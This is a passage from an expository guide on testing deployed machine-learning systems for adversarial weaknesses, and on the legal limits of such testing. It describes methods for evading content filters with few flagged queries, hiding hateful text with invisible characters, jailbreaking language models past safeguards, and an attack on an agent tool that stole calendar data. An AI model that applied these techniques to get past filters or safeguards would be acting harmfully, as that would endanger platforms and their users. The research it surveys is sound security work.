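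Chen and colleagues tested the newer release by inserting errors of the size that earlier patches had caused, rather than by using actual patches. Their results therefore show what happens after a patch has worked. Sato and colleagues had attacked a model that detected lane lines, whereas the newer release planned the car's path directly from camera images, so the 97.5% success rate from 2020 may not apply to it.

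The results are even less certain to apply to Tesla's or General Motors' systems. Sato and colleagues tried their method on three OpenPilot lane models with very different designs. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time on the model they were built for, but only 63% of the time on average when moved to another model. A patch might do even worse on another company's system, and the researchers had no way to check. They argue that systems with similar designs should share the weakness, which is plausible but doesn't give a success rate.

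Apollo, from Baidu, and Autoware, which an industry foundation maintains, are open platforms for self-driving vehicles. They handle more of the driving than OpenPilot does, but ordinary drivers don't install them in their own cars. Companies and research groups adapt them to particular vehicles, each with its own sensors, maps and settings. A researcher can download either platform, but she would need to know what the operator changed before she could say anything about a vehicle on the road.

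### Models inside phone apps

Many companies put a copy of their model on every customer's phone without publishing anything. Suppose a fraudster wants to borrow money in someone else's name through a lending app. The app asks for a short video, then uses one model to check that a live person is in front of the camera and another to compare the face with the photo on an identity card. If these models run on the phone, both the fraudster and a researcher can study them at home.

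*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. More than half of these included a check for a live person. In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the developers had not encrypted the models, so anyone could get them by unpacking the app.

Encryption often did little to protect models, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Sun and colleagues built a simple tool that copied models from the phone's memory after the app had decrypted them. They selected 82 apps that appeared to have encrypted models, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29, and extracted models from 18. Many of the other apps wouldn't start the feature without a local phone number or bank account, so a researcher may have to become a customer to test a model that is already on her phone.

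*THEMIS* (2025), a more recent study of a narrower sample, found even less protection. Of the 63,121 Google Play apps it covers, 403 contained models in Google's TFLite format. Only 21 of the 1,366 models were encrypted, and the study's tool recovered 19 of those.

Results from one app can carry over exactly to others, because many developers buy their models from the same suppliers. Sun and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the encrypted files and found the same live-person detector in 81 apps. The models they extracted from 18 apps affected 347 apps in total. An attacker who has the model also doesn't need a transfer attack. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) describes direct attacks on models from iPhone apps, each first converted into a trainable form.

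Researchers can still learn little from the phone about the rest of the lending system, such as whether the lender repeats the face check on its server or compares the application with credit records. Sun and colleagues argue that stolen models would make this kind of fraud easier, but their experiments tested only whether the models could be stolen.

The fraudster may not need to fool the model, since he controls the phone it runs on. *Beyond the Model* (2023) describes an attack on the code that prepares the model's input. The researchers managed to insert the attack code into 261 of 320 Android apps that used Google's ML Kit, and most of the apps they then tried no longer worked properly, whatever the input. This sabotage wouldn't get anyone a loan, but it suggests that a test limited to adversarial examples could miss an easier attack.

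### Mail and malware filters

Open-source mail filters are useful targets because a researcher can install one on her own server and send it real mail without asking permission. SpamAssassin, for example, has been running on mail servers for more than twenty years. It adds up points from hand-written rules, checks on the sender and a statistical text classifier, and marks a message as spam when the total passes a threshold that the administrator sets.

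Her installation won't match anyone else's, though, because administrators choose their own rules and thresholds, and the text classifier learns from each site's mail. If she repeats the test with several typical configurations, her results are more likely to apply to other offices that use SpamAssassin. They would still be much weaker evidence about Gmail or Defender, which can learn from the mail of millions of customers.

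ClamAV, a widely used open malware scanner, is less suitable because it mainly looks for signatures of known malware. Researchers would therefore learn little about attacks on machine learning by trying to evade it.

### Language models and agents

Open-weight language models, such as the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, are widely used and easy to download. A company that uses one may train it further, compress it to save memory, give it private instructions and filter its inputs and outputs. Outsiders often don't know which model a product uses, let alone which version. A successful attack on the downloaded weights shows a weakness in the original model, but the company's changes may remove that weakness or make it worse.

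Agent software lets a language model read files, run commands and use other programs. The software can be open while the model stays closed. Google publishes the code of its Gemini command-line tool, for example, but runs the Gemini model on its own servers. Researchers can inspect the same release that users install. Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack on this tool that stole calendar data, and the attack depended on an add-on's default settings. A similar agent with a different model or stricter approvals might resist it, so researchers testing agent software need to record the release number, the add-ons and the approval settings. They also need to record the date, because Google can change the model without changing the program on the user's computer.

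### The dispute over secrecy

Companies say they keep their systems closed to make attacks harder and to protect their investment in development. Many researchers reply that security shouldn't depend on secrecy, because attackers may find out how the system works anyway. They add that outsiders can find flaws in an open system, which the owner can then fix. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that no security measure stops an attacker with unlimited resources, and that defences are meant to increase the resources an attack requires. By that standard secrecy is a legitimate defence, and its value depends on how much harder it makes an attack.

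Secrecy seems to add little protection for models on phones. Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and still obtained more than half of the encrypted models they managed to activate. Secrecy works better when the system stays on the company's own servers, as Facebook's does.

Even then, keeping the model secret may not hinder attackers much. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, argued in 2022 that optimising an adversarial example is "not the expensive part" of an attack, and that more of the effort goes into the engineering needed to produce many different attacks that don't share an obvious pattern. If he is right, stealing the model saves an attacker only the smaller part of the work, and publishing it would help attackers less than companies fear.

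The argument about investment is stronger, but it has little to do with robustness, because a secret model can be just as easy to fool as a public one. Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save about $772,000 in development costs, most of it a year's pay for five engineers. A licence to use one supplier's models offline cost between $50,000 and $200,000 a year. They also found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, which suggests that some were already avoiding the fee.

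There is little evidence that open targets get repaired, although openness makes repairs easier to test. Sato and colleagues put five simple defences in front of OpenPilot's model and could see how each affected normal driving. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. They also considered checking the lanes with laser scanners or detailed maps, but scanners cost $4,000 or more per car at the time and the maps need constant upkeep. An outsider can therefore find a flaw in open code and have no affordable fix to offer. Later work by Chen and colleagues doesn't show whether Comma.ai fixed the problem, because they inserted the errors themselves.

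Many open products also have few people to do the repairs. In their sample of 30 products, Nahar and colleagues found that 13 had a single core contributor and only eight had any tests of the model. They found no visible security practices specific to machine learning.

Companies with closed models didn't respond much better. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors about leaked models, and five replied. One hadn't known that its models could leak, and another hadn't understood what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect the models. The fifth, which already used encryption, began work on stronger protection. These responses were all about keeping the models secret, which was what Sun and colleagues had asked about.

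Research on defences has a similar emphasis. For models that run on phones and other devices, researchers have put far more work into hiding the models than into making them harder to fool. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on such models. About half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, and none addressed adversarial attacks, although roughly a third of the attack papers were about them. Device makers may still be able to use general defences against adversarial examples that were developed elsewhere.

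### Questions to ask before choosing a target

To check that a version is deployed, a researcher can compare the fingerprint of a model file with that of the file in the current app, or check a program's release number. She should then use that version in every test. Sato and colleagues ran their main tests on OpenPilot 0.7.0 but their simulated crashes on 0.6.6, which makes the results harder to combine.

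A project can attract thousands of programmers on GitHub and still have few users, so its popularity there is a poor measure of use. Nahar and colleagues found no reliable way to count users and had to combine app-store downloads, website traffic and the developers' own claims. The researcher also needs to consider whether a successful attack would harm any of those users. Ten million people have downloaded a text scanner, but a lending app with far fewer customers may be a better system to test.

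A researcher testing an open system should list everything between the attacker's input and the harm, and mark which parts she has. The list includes the car's own brakes and the driver for OpenPilot, and the server for a lending app. If a missing part could stop the attack, she can test several plausible versions of that part, as Chen and colleagues did with emergency braking.

A researcher who wants to confirm her result in the field usually can't rely on the developer to do it, because 29 of the 30 products that Nahar and colleagues studied collect no usage data. She may be able to confirm it herself with her own phone, mail server or car, provided that the test endangers nobody. To claim that a closed competing product has the same weakness, she has to try the attack on that product, as other researchers have done with traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars.

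## Testing a closed system from the outside

A researcher who tests a closed product sends her inputs to the product itself, so she doesn't have to build a copy of it or show that anyone uses it. But she sees very little of how it works and may not be able to send many inputs. When Carlini urged the field to attack real systems, he pointed out that attackers have only limited query access to a content filter and almost none to a malware detector.

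The researcher chooses a service or buys a product, decides which result will count as a failure, and checks how it handles ordinary inputs. Then she sends altered inputs, repeats the test, and records dates and versions. Each step can go wrong without her noticing.

### Choosing or buying the product

Anyone who can afford a car can test its advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) from the outside. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device that can be fitted to other cars. They used "phantoms", which are flat images of people, vehicles or road signs projected onto the road or shown on a digital billboard. The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian. It also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in a billboard advertisement. The Mobileye device issued false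 notifications about projected road signs.

Nassi and colleagues needed no code or model to run their test, which covered everything from the picture to the brakes. Sato and colleagues had to combine separate experiments to cover the same range for OpenPilot. A car stopping in traffic also matters in itself, regardless of its object detector's output.

The result doesn't explain why the Tesla stopped. Its other sensors, such as radar, should have found nothing solid where the pedestrian appeared to be. Nassi and colleagues think the car probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and relies on the camera when the other sensors detect nothing, which would put the fault in the rule that combines the sensor readings. They also describe phantoms as a fundamental flaw in detection models that weren't trained to tell real objects from fake ones. Both explanations may be right, but they would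 require different fixes, and a tester can't tell which fault is present by watching how the car behaves.

The researchers built a defence from four small neural networks that check an object's light, context, surface and depth. It reached a true-positive rate of 0.994 with no false positives. But an outsider can't install it in a Tesla, so these figures don't show how the car would behave with it.

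Outsiders can still learn which properties of an input matter. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes experiments in which the Mobileye 630 PRO ignored a road sign's colour and surroundings. This suggested that an attacker could hide a sign in a printed advertisement, and a car fitted with the device did mistake one for a real sign. The finding doesn't depend on knowing which component ignores colour.

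Researchers can buy a product without testing it. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams et al., 2025) studied whether flashing emergency lights make driver-assistance systems lose sight of a vehicle, after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The paper describes the work as an assessment of seven commercial systems, including a Tesla Model 3. In one experiment, the team recorded a parked car through the Tesla's front camera for 30 seconds and switched on the parked car's emergency lights halfway through. The detectors' confidence that the footage showed a car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off, but fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in three of the four detectors once they were on.

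The researchers ran those four public detectors on the recordings because they had no access to Tesla's own. The experiment shows that flashing lights can spoil the Tesla camera's pictures enough to confuse common detectors, but not that a Tesla would miss the car. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the real causes of the crashes may differ from what they found. They asked manufacturers to check the result on their own systems. Tesla thanked them but replied that such changes to the environment fell outside its reward programme for reporting flaws.

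Researchers testing an online service can often choose between a platform that people use and an application programming interface (API), through which a company sells a model's answers to other programmers. An API is usually much easier to test. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) tested a commercial detector of nudity and adult content that scored each picture from 1 to 5. The seller expected customers to submit such pictures, so it charged the same for every query regardless of the score. A social network that runs the same detector might show the poster no score and suspend the account. A test of the API measures only the detector, so the researcher has to work out separately how the platform's own measures would affect an attack.

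### What counts as a failure

A researcher who wants to know whether a photo-sharing site's nudity filter can be evaded has to decide in advance what counts as an evasion. If she counts every picture that uploads without an error message, she will include pictures that the site removes an hour later or hides from everyone except the poster. She could instead use a second account to check whether the picture is still visible after a week. A week is a guess, since she doesn't know how long the site takes to decide, but others can repeat the test if she reports the waiting time.

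Most sites reveal only the final decision, so an outside tester can't distinguish a picture that barely passed the filter from one that passed easily. A tiny change to the model might block the first but probably not the second. The tester can estimate the margin by sending several slightly different versions of a successful picture, but this takes more queries.

Failure is harder to define for language models. Researchers often test them with jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, and then have to decide whether the answer is harmful. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many researchers leave this decision to another language model, and that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. The paper also describes how a product can get an almost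 perfect score if its output filter works much like the judge, because the filter blocks nearly everything the judge would count. Harmful answers that both miss don't appear in the results.

As with the email filter, the researcher also needs to send unaltered inputs as a baseline. Driver-assistance systems make mistakes even without an attacker, and a Tesla has mistaken the moon for a yellow traffic light. If 80 of 100 unaltered pictures pass the photo filter, an attack that gets 90 through has raised the pass rate by only ten percentage points. She should also alter harmless pictures in the same way. If the site blocks those too, it may be rejecting anything that looks edited.

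### An error without a location

A baseline can show that an alteration caused an error, but not which stage of the pipeline made it. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) inserted invisible, zero-width characters into "I wanna kill you", and Google Translate turned the sentence into the Italian for "I love you". The only visible sign of the added characters was the character counter, which showed 31 instead of 16.

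They then tested 12 commercial language services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. From a public collection of 1,430 hateful sentences, they kept the 1,094 that contained a word their software recognised as negative. They sent each sentence in its original form as a baseline, then with one invisible character in the middle of every negative word, and then with one between each letter and the next in those words.

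The alterations affected 11 of the 12 services, eight of them strongly. The median negativity score from Microsoft's sentiment service fell from 0.95 to 0.24 with one invisible character per negative word, and to 0.05 with many. The exception was Amazon's sentiment service, whose median was 0.86 in all three cases. Some of the 11 effects were small. The median score from Microsoft's detector of offensive content fell from 0.99 to 0.97 with one character per word and to 0.86 with many, which might still be high enough for a website to block most of the sentences.

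Pajola and Conti thought the weakness was in the step that converts text into numbers before it reaches the model. This step looks up each word or character in a fixed vocabulary. A word with an invisible character inside it isn't in the vocabulary, so the software either drops it or replaces it with a symbol for "unknown". If "hate" disappears from a sentence, a model may not classify the rest as negative.

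To see what this would look like from outside, they built six sentiment classifiers whose designs they knew. They counted how often each one called a negative tweet positive:

| Design of the classifier | Original tweets | One invisible character per negative word | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading words, unknown words dropped | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Neural network reading characters, unknown characters kept as a symbol | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
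| Neural network reading characters, unknown characters dropped | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

They then looked for these patterns in the commercial services. IBM's services tended to get worse as the number of invisible characters rose, like the classifier in the second row. The two detectors of hateful or offensive text changed little, as expected if they read characters and discard unknown ones. The translation services fit the patterns less well. Amazon's and IBM's handled one invisible character per word but not many, while Google's and Microsoft's failed with one and got worse with more. Pajola and Conti suspected that all four read characters, but they couldn't explain why two of them withstood the milder attack.

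A matching pattern is weak evidence, because different designs can produce the same one. Google might also correct spelling or split words into fragments, which none of the six classifiers did. So the mistranslation could have come from a cleaning step that failed to remove the invisible characters, from the vocabulary, or from a model that had not been trained on such text. An outsider sees only the Italian sentence and can't check the output of each stage, as somebody with access to the system could.

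Removing the invisible characters at the start should fix the mistranslation whichever later stage is at fault, and it restored the original scores when Pajola and Conti tried it on an open sentiment tool. Not knowing which stage is at fault matters more when researchers draw conclusions, because anyone who cites the mistranslation as evidence that Google's translation model is fragile may be blaming the model for a failure to clean the input.

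Language-model products have the same problem on a larger scale. Rando and colleagues note that an outsider usually tests a whole system, which may process the prompt before the model sees it, process the answer afterwards, and apply other defences. A refusal might come from any of these. If the model can also call other programs, researchers often can't see what happened between calls, so they can't tell how close a failed attack came to working.

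### Queries that raise alarms

Researchers often measure the efficiency of a query attack by the total number of queries it sends. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is misleading for security systems, because some queries harm the attacker far more than others. For example, a site will post a holiday photo, but if it detects a forbidden picture, it may restrict or close the account. They call a query flagged if the system classifies it as bad, whether or not it really is.

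Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 queries to get one picture past a photo site's filter. The filter flags half of them, and the site bans an account after ten flags. The attack uses up 5,000 ÷ 10 = 500 accounts. Readers can't see this obstacle in a paper that reports only the number of queries.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks on a public image classifier, treating each picture's original label as the forbidden one. An older attack called OPT typically needed 9,731 queries, of which 4,975 were flagged. If accounts were banned after ten flags, OPT would use up 498 of them. A more efficient attack, RayS, needed 328 queries, 244 of them flagged, which would use up about 25 accounts. The two attacks measure the size of the alteration differently, so these figures aren't a fair comparison. In all six attack settings, the classifier flagged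 at least half of the queries.

The reason is how these attacks search. The attacker repeatedly has one version of the picture that the filter accepts and another that it rejects, and wants to find where between them the filter's decision changes. The quickest method is to try the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. With 1,000 possible steps between the two versions, this takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them.

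Debenedetti and colleagues compare searching with few flagged queries to a puzzle about dropping eggs from a building. Someone with only one egg must start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time to find the highest floor from which it survives. An attacker can likewise start from the accepted version and move towards the rejected one in small steps. This can take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. An attacker willing to accept two flags can take large steps first and small ones afterwards, and needs at most about 63 queries.

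They propose counting the cost of an attack as

cost = (all queries × cost of any query) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

Suppose a new account on the photo site costs the attacker $5, so that each of the ten flags before a ban costs $0.50, and that every query costs a tenth of a cent. Three invented attacks then compare as follows:

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts used up | Cost |
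|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | $2,510 |
| B | 20,000 | 100 | 10 | $70 |
| C | 5,000,000 | 50 | 5 | $5,025 |

A is the best attack by total queries, although it costs about 36 times as much as B. C is the best by flagged queries, although it costs the most. Some published attacks resemble C. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises the stealthy attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues because some of them send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which can also be expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues had already found that, for one way of measuring the alteration, their stealthy attacks needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries as the originals, and they concluded that such attacks were probably impractical.

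The ranking depends on how much more a flag costs than an ordinary query. If ordinary queries cost a tenth as much, attack C would cost $525 and beat attack A, though B would still be cheapest. Companies don't publish this ratio, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimated it from the rules of two social networks. Facebook stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed up to 1,000 photos in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers took to mean five to ten. From these limits, they guessed that a flag costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

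They then tried RayS and a stealthy version of it on 200 pictures, using the commercial detector's API. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform used this detector and applied Facebook's limit of seven violations, an attacker would need about 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the stealthy one. These account numbers are calculated by combining one company's detector with another company's rules, and nobody tested them on a platform.

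Even 12 accounts may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that a platform judges each account separately. The platform might notice that several accounts are posting variations of the same picture. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't count defences that look for patterns across a sequence of queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) similarly objects that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert defenders. An attacker can avoid these flags by preparing the picture entirely on another model, but such a transfer attack is less likely to work.

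The commercial detector was also much harder to evade than the public models. To fool it, the researchers had to allow changes of up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale for each colour, compared with 8 in their other tests, and people could see the changes. They attributed the difficulty to a constraint that laboratory tests often omit. Real services accept ordinary image files, in which a colour value can't change by less than one step, but many attacks depend on much smaller changes. This explanation is plausible, but it is another guess made from outside the system.

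A researcher can use these two counts to plan her test, because a ban ends her experiment just as it ends an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can calculate what an attack would require under the rules that apply to them.

### Repeating the test

Queries also cost researchers money, which has kept tests of commercial systems small. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the few earlier query attacks on such systems used only three to five samples each. An attack that works on all five pictures in a test might still have a true success rate as low as 55%, since an attack with that rate would succeed on all five in about one test in twenty. With three pictures, the true rate might be as low as 37%. Both figures assume that the researcher chose the pictures at random and didn't pick the easiest ones.

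Researchers also have to run the same input several times, because the result can vary. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so one harmful answer doesn't show how often the prompt works. In a car test, the light, speed and angle change from run to run. Researchers have to report every run, including the failures, because a video of one successful run doesn't show how many other runs there were.

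A product may change during a test that takes weeks. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update many influential closed language models silently, so outsiders can't be sure which version they are testing or whether a later version behaves the same way. Suppose a jailbreak works in March and fails in May. The company may have retrained the model to resist a whole class of such prompts, or it may have added a filter that recognises this one. Users are safer in both cases, but a reworded prompt might immediately get past the filter.

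Repeating the same prompts therefore mainly tests whether the company has dealt with those prompts. The researcher also needs to try new ones, as a real attacker would. Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they think the worst case has barely improved, since attackers can still get harmful answers from most models. A low success rate for old jailbreaks is not evidence against that view.

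She can detect some silent changes by sending a fixed set of inputs at the beginning and end of each day. Suppose the photo filter accepts 60 of 100 altered pictures on Monday. On Friday she tries an improved attack, and the filter accepts only 30 of 100. If she resends Monday's pictures and the filter now accepts only 25 of them, the filter has probably changed, and the new attack may even be slightly better than the old one. Without that check, she might conclude that the improvement made the attack worse. To compare two attacks properly, she should send both on the same day in random order. Stable results for the fixed set don't prove that nothing changed, because an update may affect only inputs she didn't include.

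For a physical product, the record should include the hardware model, the software version, the date and the exact conditions. Published accounts of the phantom attacks give different durations for the stop sign that stopped the Tesla. The project page by Nassi and colleagues gives 125 milliseconds. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarising a *Wired* article about the research, gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye device. The figures may come from different experiments, or somebody may have attached one to the wrong product. Someone who showed a newer Tesla a 125-millisecond sign and got no reaction couldn't tell whether Tesla had fixed the weakness or the sign had been too brief. Feldman and colleagues identified one of their two car makers only as "manufacturer C", so other researchers can't repeat that part of their work.

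The researcher's account can affect the result as much as the system's version does. A site like Facebook may be stricter with suspicious accounts, so each flagged picture can change how it treats the next one. If the researcher sends all the unaltered pictures first and then the altered ones, the altered ones face a stricter system, and the attack looks weaker than it is. Mixing them in random order spreads this effect across both kinds.

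A researcher can't learn from one new account how the site treats other people. An account with no friends that posts an unusual number of borderline pictures is a poor substitute for one that has posted holiday photos for ten years. She could repeat the test from several accounts of different ages and report the results separately. But each extra account takes more work and makes the test easier for the site to notice, and opening them may break the site's terms of use.

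## Legal and ethical limits on testing without permission

Suppose the researcher goes ahead with her test of the photo site's nudity filter without asking the company, because she expects it to refuse or to treat her accounts differently once it knows about them. She opens five accounts under invented names and writes a program that uploads 2,000 pictures over two weeks, half of them altered. She uses a sixth account to check which ones stay visible.

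Most of this plan puts only her accounts at risk. Some steps she might be tempted to add, such as breaking into the site's servers to see why a picture failed, are crimes almost everywhere. Many steps between these two extremes are legally unclear, and the risk depends on the country and on how the company reacts.

### The site's own terms

Terms of use are a contract between a company and its users. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical set based on Google's terms for programmers. Under these terms, users may not reverse engineer the software, disrupt the service, keep permanent copies of its content, make derivative works, or misrepresent where content came from. Sending an altered picture breaks none of these rules, but a photo site is likely to also prohibit automated posting, false names and nudity, all of which the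 researcher's plan involves.

The company usually penalizes the researcher by closing her account. It could also sue for breach of contract, though it would have trouble showing that 2,000 uploads had cost it much. Even a small risk of a lawsuit can stop a study, because the researcher or her university would have to pay lawyers long before a court ruled.

Using invented names also raises the question of fraud, the subject of *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). Fraud usually means deceiving someone to get money or property, so opening free accounts on a photo site is a weak example. A researcher who gave false company details to get free credits from a firm that sells its filter would face greater legal risk.

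### Hacking law in the United States

Kumar and colleagues picked out two provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The first covers people who access a computer without authorisation, or exceed the access they have, and obtain information. The second covers people who knowingly send a program, code or command and intentionally cause damage. Violating either is a crime, and people who suffer a loss can also sue.

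In 2020, American courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access, so whether a study was a crime could depend on where it was done. Federal appeal courts in Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas included access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking an agreement or a policy. Those in New York and California required the user to get past a technical barrier to information that was closed to her.

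Kumar and colleagues went through the main kinds of attack under both readings, assuming an ordinary paying user who sees only the system's answers:

| Attack | Illegal access, narrow reading | Illegal access, broad reading | Illegal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Stealing a model through queries | No | Possible | No |
| Inferring private training data | No | Possible | No |
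| Making the model do a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model as someone downloads it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting ordinary software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evasion carries the least legal risk because the filter misclassifies one picture and otherwise keeps working. But the "no" under the broad reading depends on the terms that Kumar and colleagues assumed, and a photo site's stricter terms might have changed the answer to "possible" in 2020.

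The Supreme Court largely removed that risk in 2021. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police officer had searched a police database to sell what he found. The Court decided that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. Kumar and colleagues had predicted this kind of narrow ruling. In *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*, the law firm Kaufman & Canoles says the decision reined in the Act's use against ordinary conduct. The Court didn't decide whether a written rule can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can.

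An evasion test on a live site can also accidentally poison the filter, because some filters learn from users' corrections. If the researcher appeals against a blocked picture to see what happens, the altered picture may end up in the training data with the wrong label. The Act requires intent to cause damage, so an accident probably isn't a crime, but she should avoid such appeals.

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher has to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify by calling it research. The department also listed conduct that isn't enough by itself for a federal charge,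 including breaking an access rule in a site's terms and using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms, so a researcher who uses invented names there is unlikely to be prosecuted for that alone.

Part of her study might not count as security research. A malware scanner that misses malware plainly has a security flaw, but a nudity filter protects people from unwanted pictures, and a prosecutor might see its mistakes as a content moderation issue. This matters only if she has broken the Act.

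The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher, as the legal news site Mondaq points out in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, and the Justice Department can replace it, as it replaced its 2014 policy.

A researcher's legal position gets worse if the company closes her accounts and tells her to stay away. The US Department of Justice still wants to prosecute people who have no authorisation at all to use a computer, and a researcher who comes back under new names after a warning looks much more like one of them. Many query attacks need a steady supply of new accounts, so testing them realistically makes legal trouble more likely.

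### Getting round technical protection

American copyright law has a separate rule, section 1201, against getting round a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Uploading a picture through the normal form doesn't do that, even if the picture fools the filter, because the researcher gains no access to anyone's software. Decrypting a model from a phone app, as Sun and colleagues did, comes much closer. (Whether copyright protects a trained model's parameters at all is unsettled.)

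Every three years the government can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201, the anti-hacking provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended renewing an exemption for good-faith security research on computer programs and refusing a new one for research on the trustworthiness of AI. The Library of Congress accepted these recommendations. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the rejected proposal included research on generative AI systems that produce biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

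Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, thought the exemption wouldn't have helped. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, she found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms. A company can close an account even if copyright law permits the research. The office added that its refusal was not a judgement on the research's value, and that petitioners could return with more evidence in the next round.

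The refusal matters less for attacks on classifiers than for studies of chatbots. A researcher who decrypts a malware detector to find out how criminals could evade it may be able to use the exemption that the office renewed, because that work is security research. A researcher who decrypts a face-matching model to measure racial bias has a weaker claim to the exemption.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

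The British *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is broader than the current American law. *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* (Raywood, 2019) summarises the offence as making a computer perform any function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence doesn't require causing damage or getting past a technical barrier. The photo site has authorised its users to upload pictures, but it is unclear whether that authorisation covers a user who gives a false name and uploads with a script. The Act has no defence for good-faith research.

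Prosecutions of researchers seem to be rare, but organisations can't rely on that. Raywood reports that lawyers told NCC Group, a British security company, that its risk of prosecution was small. As a publicly listed company, it still felt unable to do work that might break the law. A university could easily reach the same conclusion.

In December 2025 the security minister promised to create a legal defence for researchers, and the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 placed the reform in a National Security Bill, Computer Weekly reported (*Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*). The defence may not help the photo-filter study. People briefed on the plans told The Record that it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to do the tests in person, stop as soon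 as they found a flaw, and be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which only about 300 people hold.

Uploading altered pictures isn't scanning, and an evasion study can't measure how often an attack works if it stops at the first success. The researcher also couldn't give the work to a student. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may be wider. Until Parliament passes it, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies as it stands.

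European Union countries write their own criminal laws on hacking, but a 2013 directive sets a minimum. They must punish anyone who intentionally accesses a system without right by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. A nudity filter might count as a security measure, but fooling it doesn't give anyone access to the system. The photo-filter study is therefore probably outside the minimum offence, though countries can forbid more.

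Some countries instead protect researchers. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in 2025, and Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) lists some of the conditions. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately, and may not install malware or flood a service with traffic. Within ten days of the repair, they must delete any data they obtained. The duty to report immediately complicates a two-week experiment, since the company may change the filter on day three. The researcher would have to report the first success and ask the company to wait, so the company would know about her during the rest of the experiment.

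The same article lists places that have protections for security professionals. The list comes from CyberUp, which campaigns to reform the British law, and it includes the United States, where a company can still sue a researcher whom the government has decided not to prosecute. So a study like this one wouldn't necessarily be safe in a listed country.

### Privacy law and ethics review

Testing a nudity filter requires pictures of naked people. If anyone in them is identifiable, European and British data protection law applies, and the researcher needs a legal basis for using the pictures and has to keep them secure. Both sets of law make allowances for research but don't exempt it. People whose pictures are in a public data set may not have agreed to be there, let alone to have the pictures uploaded to a company's servers. The researcher could use computer-generated pictures, but the filter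 might treat those differently.

Possessing sexual images of children is a serious crime, so an outsider can't legally test how well a filter catches them, even though they are the most important content to catch.

University ethics review can miss harmful studies. In the United States, review boards oversee research on human subjects, which broadly means collecting information about living people by interacting with them or using their private data. A board may reasonably decide that a test of a photo filter involves no human subjects and needs no review. That decision doesn't show that the study is harmless, and even full approval wouldn't give the researcher the company's permission or protect her in court.

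### Harm to other people

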